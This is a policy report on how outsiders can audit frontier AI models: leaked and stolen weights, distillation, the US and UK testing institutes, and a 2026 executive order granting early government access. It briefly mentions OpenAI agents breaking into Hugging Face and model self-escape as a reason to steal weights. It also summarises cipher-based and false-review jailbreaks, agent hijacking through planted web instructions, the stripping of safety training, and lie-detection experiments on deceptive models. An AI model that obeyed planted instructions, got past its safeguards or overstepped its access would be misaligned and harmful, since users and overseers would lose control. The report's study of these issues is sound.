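# Audit Agreements for Frontier AI Models: Giving Outsiders Access Without Leaks or Theft

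## What a leaked or stolen model can and cannot tell an outsider

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, test them and decide who may use them. They also make claims about how much a model could help someone planning a cyberattack, how reliably it refuses, and how closely the company monitors it. Governments, customers and researchers would like someone outside the company to check these claims, but most of what a checker needs is on the company's computers. An outsider can get access through an agreement with the company, a law that compels the company to grant it, or a leaked or stolen copy or login.

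A thief can take a model without asking permission or giving the company a chance to tidy up beforehand. How far theft can replace slow negotiations over access depends on what a copy of the model contains and how much of the company's conduct it would reveal.

### Weights, evaluations and audits

A trained model is stored as a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, has said that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, large enough to make theft difficult but not impossible (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American policy research organization RAND (2024), lists only two other things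 a thief would need. One is the computing power to run the model, which was then estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The other is the architecture, the layout of the network, which the thief might work out from the weights themselves. The thief would not have to repeat the training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is an outsider's broader check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. It may include evaluations. Both depend on what the outsider can see. Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, as any customer does. White-box access also includes the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer, whether or not the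 outsider may take a copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues, 2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to source code, training data and the company's internal test results, and describes both this and white-box access as highly limited in practice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also separates access to the model from information about it and from the time an evaluator has to work, since a developer can provide plenty of one and little of the others.

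When secrets are at stake, the parties often look for a third party that both the developer and those relying on the result trust to see the secrets and report conclusions.

### Four different losses

Talk of "stolen" or "leaked" AI runs together four events that leave outsiders holding very different things.

Theft of a model's weights is the most serious risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international panel of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025. But RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports on Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta was already giving LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them when a copy began to circulate online.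 The leak gave many more people access to a leading model, but researchers already had a lawful way to request it.

An unauthorized login gives an outsider much less. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private chat group reached Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a supplier of training data. They got in on the day of the announcement and still had access when the story broke. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.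 As far as is publicly known, the group could use the model but did not have its weights.

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but object when competitors distill them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation that covered those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reported that the agencies estimated billions of tokens had been taken since at least late 2024.

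Distillation cannot steal a whole model, as Toner told the Senate, but it lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training. The student has its own weights, and Anthropic thinks it is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) paraphrases Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying in April 2026 that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones. Because the student is a different model, a dangerous answer from it gives an auditor only weak evidence about the teacher.

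Some leaks expose a company's internal information or code but not its model. Toner cites a 2023 incident in which an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts how Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in March 2026. Such material may be more useful to an auditor than the weights. A later RAND study found algorithmic know-how in code, documentation, communications and people's heads, and a company's reasons for releasing a model are presumably in much the same places.

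### What a holder of the weights could examine

The most obvious gain for an outsider who had the weights of a closed frontier model would be freedom to test it. They could ask the model any question any number of times, with no usage limits and no company log of the tests.

The holder could also remove the safeguards. Some are separate programs that screen prompts and responses, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that anyone with the weights can leave these out. Others come from training and take a little work to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how one team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model, for under $200 of computing, and another did something similar with roughly a hundred training examples. Those models are now old, and researchers have since worked on safeguards that resist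 tampering, but so far without robust success.

With the safeguards gone, the holder could find out what the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for this kind of worst-case test on open-weight models, those whose developers publish the weights, because users can retrain them for harm. The test would also be informative about a closed model, but it wouldn't show whether the safeguards on the real service work, because the company's filters would still be on its own servers.

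Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an earlier exercise in which one team had a model's weights and training data and another could only query the model. Only the first team uncovered a hidden objective in the model. This is good evidence for white-box auditing but weaker evidence of what a thief could learn, because a thief with only the weights would lack the training data.

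Their own experiments suggest that an auditor may not need the whole file. They trained small detectors to tell lies from honest replies in four open-weight language models, and varied how much of each model's internal activity, or activations, the detectors received. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the activations of a single layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that one layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, though detectors for one of the four models kept improving. Even the best-equipped detectors fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from their training.

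Seeing inside the model helped a good deal with detecting lies, and most of that help came from a part that a developer could let an auditor read without handing over a copy of the model. Searching for a hidden objective, however, may well require more access.

### What the file leaves out

Someone holding a leaked or stolen model would first have to show that it was the right one, because developers revise their models and the file might be an early version or one the company never released. Comparing its answers with those of the public service would help somewhat, but the service may add filters and instructions that change the answers, and an unreleased model has no public service to compare it with. The developer, though it is the party under examination, is far better placed to authenticate the copy. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, notes that a company could train a model to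 react to a secret passphrase and so recognize its own property later.

The weights also reveal little about how the company made them. Banerjee thinks a thief would learn the architecture and not much else, unless the company had trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief might extract some of their contents. Attacks designed to recover training information might reveal a little more.

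The largest gap concerns the company itself. Toner's testimony lists the information that would be most valuable to share:

- the results of the company's tests for capabilities and risks
- the goals or specifications it trains its models to pursue
- its analysis of why its risk management is good enough, sometimes called a safety case
- how it uses AI internally, and how far it has automated its own research
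- reports from whistleblowers

A thief could rerun some tests, but could not learn from the weights what the company's own tests had found or what anybody did about the results. The weights also don't show whether staff let the model work unsupervised on the company's systems, or who reads the alerts when it misbehaves. Two companies could hold identical weights and differ widely in how carefully they use them.

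### Theft as a method of checking

Even when outsiders could answer a question by studying a model's weights, a stolen copy makes bad evidence, partly because it brings legal danger. In January 2026, Linwei Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act, for taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. Ding was not an auditor and did not take weights, but anyone who took weights for a better reason could hardly count on prosecutors to overlook it.

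Anyone who published findings from a stolen model would in effect be admitting to having it. Other researchers could not repeat the tests without getting the stolen copy themselves, and the company could deny that the copy was genuine. A government with a spy service might care less about the law, but Banerjee expects it to keep quiet too, because publishing would harm its diplomatic relations.

A stolen copy would also become outdated when the developer released a new model, and whoever held it would have to steal again to keep up. A distiller with working accounts can switch to the new model instead. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A researcher who mainly wants to practice white-box methods on a strong model can legally download an open-weight one, since these trail the frontier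 by only several months, according to the *Singapore Consensus*.

Stealing a model to prove it is dangerous would also create a new hazard, a second copy that is less well guarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen closed weights could circulate without any of the usual mitigations, among people who face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that developers do.

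Theft is useful as a comparison, but on present evidence it has no track record as a way of auditing. Banerjee's list of reasons to steal weights includes misuse with the safeguards removed, sale to other states, early use of an unreleased model to speed up one's own research, public release on ideological grounds, and escape by the model itself, but not checking the developer's claims. Press accounts of the Mythos group don't mention that purpose either, and none of the writers discussed so far proposes auditing from stolen access. The public record is thin, however, and would not include a secret assessment by an intelligence service.

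A thief has an advantage over an auditor who accepts access on the developer's terms, because the thief need not trust the developer to serve the real model. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, using small classifiers in place of language models. A detector that saw only the final answers did no better than chance at identifying these substitutions, however much data it had, but it improved with access to the model's internals. A good audit agreement needs some safeguard against this kind of substitution.

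### Access by agreement

Companies worry that giving outsiders access will lead to leaks, and past incidents give them some support. LLaMA leaked while Meta was sharing it with researchers, and the Mythos group got in through a contractor's environment. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies had probably had access to Mythos, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Even black-box access can be used to extract training data or distill a model.

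At a Senate hearing on April 22, 2026, about Chinese theft of American innovation, Toner argued that concern for intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information that could help governments and the public understand and reduce the risks of AI. She said the most important trade secrets are the models themselves, the methods and data behind them, and the chip designs, and that these overlap very little with the information outsiders most need, such as test results and how companies use their models internally. Companies can give sensitive information to the government, or to a neutral auditor who works in their offices under a non-disclosure agreement. She added that spies can already reach commercial secrets inside companies, so disclosure should be judged by how much risk it adds.

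Toner opposed forcing companies to reveal what would damage their competitiveness, and she counted weights and training recipes among the more sensitive items. An auditor looking for a hidden objective may need both. Her argument helps least with this kind of audit, because it relies on there being little overlap between what outsiders need to know and what is sensitive. The auditor needs a way to examine the model without taking a copy.

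Consent does not guarantee much of a view, either. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers worked on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. The word "independent" would not have told a reader any of this. It takes more particular questions, and the same ones apply to any arrangement:

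- Who gets in, and who chose them?
- What do they see: outputs only, the model's internals, or also the documents, logs and staff around it?
- Who pays them, and could the developer take its business elsewhere after a bad report?
- Who may publish the findings, and who may cut them first?
- What happens if the developer refuses?

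## Testing agreements with the American and British government institutes

Governments are well suited to be the trusted third party. They employ people with clearance to handle secrets, they don't depend on developers for fees, and they can act on what they learn. The United States and Britain each run a small institute that tests frontier models, and developers have voluntarily given both institutes access.

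### From two companies to five

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the American government and AI companies. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST wrote in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also work together to study how to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

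The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. A company could stop sharing its models without breaking the law, though it would be going back on its word.

The arrangement continued after a change of president. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main federal contact for testing commercial AI. CAISI renegotiated the two existing agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That autumn the center changed its name again, to the Center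 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The purpose of the agreements shifted between 2024, when NIST wrote mainly about the science of AI safety, and 2026, when it put national security first in its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST also listed among the benefits a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition". Testing American models to see how they compare with foreign ones has little to do with checking a company's claims. The same tests may well serve both purposes, but the government can keep track of the competition without telling the public anything.

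### What the testers can see

According to NIST, developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements therefore give CAISI a lawful way to test models without their full safeguards, which is one of the main advantages of having a stolen copy.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings. A good test of whether a model helps with weapons or hacking may contain secrets that officials would be reluctant to type into a company's ordinary service. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. This lets a small center borrow expertise it could hardly afford to keep on staff.

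In September 2025, two of the companies described the access in more detail. Anthropic wrote that it had given CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) early versions of its safeguards and unprotected versions of its models. It also supplied documents on how the safeguards worked and the scores its filters gave to the testers' attempts. OpenAI wrote that it had let the British testers read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for dangerous biology. This is much more than black-box access, though neither company mentioned handing over weights.

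Much about the terms remains unclear. NIST did not include the text of any agreement in its two announcements, and it left out several points that would matter to anyone relying on the results:

- how long before release a company must provide a model, and how long the testers then have
- whether testers may examine a model's weights and activations
- whether they may see company documents and logs, or ask how staff use the model internally
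- who decides what to publish, and whether the company can cut anything first
- what a company must do about a serious finding
- how either side can end the agreement

A 2026 executive order has since set up a separate framework for 30 days of early government access, which is relevant to the timing but does not settle most of the list. NIST said the drafters kept the agreements flexible so that they could respond quickly to advances in AI. That flexibility suits a fast-changing field, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to tell when a company has done less than it promised.

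The published terms cover the model and its safeguards. They don't clearly allow the institutes to check the company's conduct, such as whether it follows its own safety rules or how closely it monitors the AI systems its staff use. Based on these terms, the institutes carry out evaluations rather than audits.

### What the tests have found

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not list the evaluations, and its count appears to combine pre-release tests with later assessments and other research, so the figure is a better measure of the center's activity than of the depth of its testing.

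A few results are public. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had examined before its release. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and compared it with earlier models. They also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, based on public methods. In most cases the jailbreaks defeated the built-in safeguards that the American team tested. The institutes noted that other research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' systems.

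A test of ChatGPT Agent led to a more definite fix. OpenAI launched this product in July 2025 to browse the web and use a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI says early access helped CAISI's staff learn how the system worked, and that they later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections.

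CAISI's team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using during that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

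The UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its filters.

Government testers also got past Anthropic's safeguards, once by falsely telling the system that a human had already reviewed the material and other times by disguising requests with ciphers. They also found a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that works across many harmful requests. Anthropic decided that patching this one gap would not be enough, so it restructured the safeguards.

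These cases are good evidence that government testers can find flaws a capable company has missed. The ChatGPT Agent attack is especially persuasive because OpenAI's own engineers had seen its parts but underestimated them. However, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the accounts of the fixes themselves, and flaws a company has already repaired are among the least embarrassing to publicize. None of the accounts describes a company postponing or cancelling a release because of the testers' findings. The models involved are also old, and the public knows much less about how the latest ones did in testing.

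### Britain's access and budget

Britain set up its institute in 2023, around the time it hosted the first international AI safety summit. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading systems before their public release, works with companies to make those systems safer, and informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. Like CAISI, it relies on developers' cooperation.

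The British institute has also published findings across many models. The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* quotes its December 2025 report, which found that AI systems were outperforming researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before. The institute also disclosed that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, though this was getting harder. A jailbreak for biological misuse took them about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Pooled results like these let the public see a trend, but they are less helpful for checking a company's claims about a particular model.

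The institute has far more money than CAISI. DSIT planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the following four years. In October 2026 the British government promised an additional £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. That ratio fits the British plans before the October increase, which were for £60 million, or roughly $80 million at the same exchange rate. Budgets are an imperfect measure of how much testing each institute can do, because the British institute has given more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers and CAISI can call on experts whose salaries other agencies pay.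 But these differences seem too small to explain most of the gap.

### Who tests first

Testers can do little with money and staff if they don't have access to the model. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reported on September 9, 2026 that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without sending it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organizations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible.

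Two weeks later Politico reported an explanation: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributed Politico's story to a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

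The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This is a serious reason, because a government that learns early which security flaws a model like Mythos can find has time to fix those flaws in its own systems before more people can exploit them. Each additional organization with early access also adds some risk of a leak.

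But the same reasoning applies to Britain, which also has systems to protect and would have to wait. The delay could also hurt the developers and their American customers. British testers had found weaknesses in both companies' safeguards, which the companies then fixed, and such reports are most useful before release. In 2024 the American institute had planned to advise the companies together with the British one. The two governments could return to testing at the same time and agree to keep their findings confidential while each repairs its systems.

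The senior official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model. If so, it is odd that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to bypass the British institute. The press accounts don't explain this. American testers may have finished with earlier models in time for the British to begin, or the official may have been describing a recent policy as an established one.

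The administration framed this as a request, but the companies had reasons to comply. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The government lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models only on June 30, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which describes a wider effort to withhold the most powerful models from allies. A company that had just been released from restrictions would probably not want to risk angering the government over a voluntary arrangement with Britain.

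On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, and that American developers could again give the British institute models before release. Reuters, in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), interpreted the reversal as a softer stance toward international safety work. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters by then. It is unclear whether American testers still expect to go first or now accept the British having a model at the same time.

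Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had acknowledged that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1. He could do little else, since access required the consent of a developer that answered to another government. The additional £120 million, which Britain announced less than two weeks after the reported reversal, will pay for more testing but does not strengthen the institute's claim to access American models.

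### A small center close to the White House

The American center has easier access to American models, but it has had trouble keeping a director. One director lost the job in April 2026, within days of being hired. The next, evidently Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. MeriTalk had described Fall as newly appointed in May, when CAISI announced its three new agreements. As of early November, the head of NIST was also the center's acting director.

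The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News. Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could exploit a detailed account of an unrepaired flaw, and companies might share less if they expected the center to publish what they shared. But the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that the center can publish useful results without dangerous details. Without any reports, customers and researchers know at most that a test took place. The government may know more, but a trusted third party is supposed to report its conclusions to everyone who relies on them.

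The Associated Press compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. A car maker can't keep a bad result private by asking, and buyers can compare cars. CAISI's agreements provide for what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can decline to fix the problems testers find. Publicizing those problems would be the obvious way to put pressure on the developer, but CAISI has given that up for now.

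Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report from the news site The Information about a more formal plan, under which three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center about six months before. The two stories may describe the same change at different stages, and both rest on unnamed sources.

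Critics worry that the White House could politicize the center's decisions, or alter and mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would run such powerful institutions. Nobody has publicly shown that a report was altered, and the center's findings may be reaching officials intact, but outsiders cannot check because none have been published.

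There is also a conflict of interest, even if everyone acts in good faith. When the Associated Press asked about the center, the administration said it wants the United States to lead in AI. An unfavorable result about an American model would go first to officials responsible for that lead. One of them would be Cairncross, whose office asked the companies to keep their models from the British testers. That request temporarily removed the other government institute that might have found the same problem.

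However, the center was already weak at the Commerce Department. A White House official told The Information that there had been problems coordinating with the department, and that the center's leaders needed to be nearer to the people making decisions about AI. Some observers think closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since a center with $10 million and no permanent director has little influence, and a finding that reaches the president's advisers may have more effect than a report on NIST's website. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests it sees some benefit in a stronger tester, though it may also prefer a familiar federal office to dealing with several new regulators.

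More money would help with hiring and computing power, and closer ties to the White House might help the institutes get models on time. But the public would have no reason to trust the results without some protection for the staff and a rule about what they must publish.

Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, is a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. In August 2026 the White House had declined to release the framework for evaluating models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, quotes Trahan as arguing that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". In October Trump instead put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI.

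Trahan's argument is strongest as a case for openness. The Commerce Department is already a civilian agency, and the center stopped publishing while it was part of that department. A new law would have to include a duty to report and give the staff enough independence to report unfavorable findings.

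## The 2026 executive order and its 30 days of early government access

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. CAISI was already testing unreleased models under its own agreements. The order is narrower than those agreements because it deals almost entirely with cyberattacks, which officials had begun to worry about seriously in April, when Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. The order gives the central decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that spies on foreign communications and protects classified networks.

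### What section 3 sets up

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework, in consultation with several other offices.

The benchmark is a secret set of tests that measure a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not know how close its model is to the threshold.

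The order is somewhat unclear about how much the director of the NSA decides. It leaves "such a determination" to the director, after consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others, but the preceding sentence is about setting the threshold and does not mention judging a particular model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reads this to mean that the agencies set the threshold together and the director then decides which models have crossed it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), thinks the director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. On either reading, the order gives a developer that disagrees no right of appeal.

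The framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, which elsewhere in the order includes rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

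Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. Many news reports described the period as ending with the model's public release.

Section 3 also rules out using any of this to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A commentary in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the benchmark is nonetheless the first thing a mandatory system would need.

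### How 90 days became 30

An earlier version of the order allowed up to 90 days of early access. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that since the previous evening he had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, and David Sacks, his former AI czar and still an adviser. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

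Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favored the voluntary system even with 90 days. Other companies thought 90 days was too burdensome in such a fast-moving field. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, reported Sacks's objections that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might someday become mandatory.

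A developer would understandably want a shorter wait. Leading companies release new models every few weeks or months, so a rival could overtake a model before its first sale. A three-month wait would also use up much of the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones. Companies that build products on these models would have to wait too. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues see this risk even in the 30-day version. An industry source also asked Axios whether giving the American government 90 days of access would stop a company from sharing the model with allies that wanted to run their own tests. The dispute over British testing in September showed that this concern was reasonable and that shortening the period had not resolved it.

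WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with reviving the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put the matter off forever, because their models would only become more powerful. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept 30 days of early government access.

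Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary, and that he and another official had pushed for the clause against licensing. But the May draft, which Gizmodo printed in full, already made the framework voluntary and contained the same clause word for word. Apart from the number of days, section 3 hardly changed. Sacks may have won those other points before May 21, but the postponement itself did little for the companies beyond shortening the period by 60 days.

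The drawback of the shorter period is that a review might be too short to identify the risks. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, gave this warning in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could give the government only a few days of access and still comply with the order's text.

### What a contract would have to settle

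The order makes the government's access subject to six kinds of "appropriate" protection but defines none of them. An actual agreement would have to turn each one into terms that both sides could follow:

- **Confidentiality:** what counts as secret (the model's answers, the test results, the release date), which officials may see it, and for how long.
- **Cybersecurity:** whether officials log in to the company's servers or the government receives a copy. If it receives a copy, the contract should specify where the weights are kept, who guards them and when they must be deleted.
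- **Insider risk:** how the government vets the staff and contractors who use the model, what it logs, and how soon it must tell the company about suspected misuse.
- **Intellectual property:** who owns the test results and any tools developed during testing, and whether anyone may train another model on the outputs.
- **Use:** whether officials may only test the model or may also put it to work. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, and a developer might want to know whether its unreleased model would be helping.
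- **Nondisclosure:** what testers may tell Congress, allied governments or the public, and whether the company can object first.

The contract would also need a remedy, because section 5 of the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States. A company whose model leaked from a federal computer could not sue under the order alone. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

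Only a few of the terms are known, through people briefed at the White House. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), models under review would be stored in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access during the 30 days. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued over the framework, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If that is right, the framework restricts how a company uses a model internally before release, which goes beyond CAISI's published terms.

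### One model, day by day

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model called Heron and wants to give it to some utilities and hospitals in a little over a month. The company decides to take part and offer the government the full 30 days of early access.

| When | What happens | What the order fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | The company asks whether Heron is covered | Developers can ask; the NSA director has the deciding role | How long an answer takes; whether the company learns the threshold |
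| Day 1 | The government gets access | The six kinds of protection apply | Login or copy; safeguards on or off; how finished Heron must be |
| Days 2 to 29 | Officials test Heron | The total period is at most 30 days | Who runs the tests; whether they look beyond cyber risks; what happens if the company changes Heron partway through |
| By day 30 | The company and the government agree on partners | They choose together, with infrastructure security in mind | The criteria; the number of partners; who prevails in a disagreement |
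| Day 31 | The partners get Heron | They get it before general release | How long they have it to themselves; what they may do with it |
| Later | The company releases Heron to the public | The order creates no licensing requirement | What happens if the tests found something alarming |

Officials have since filled one of these gaps informally. At a meeting in August, they reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the product customers will use, but it also means discovering serious problems when the company is least willing to delay.

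The last row matters most. The order provides no way to block Heron, and the company could in theory release it on day 31 whatever the testers had found. In the nearest real case, though, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. The general launch came on July 9, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given it "the green light". All this happened before the framework was finished, so it is weak evidence of how the framework works, but it suggests that the government expects a say in public release as well.

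### Whether companies can refuse

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic suspended access to both models worldwide. The bureau had never before used this power to control access to an AI model. It lifted the controls later that month.

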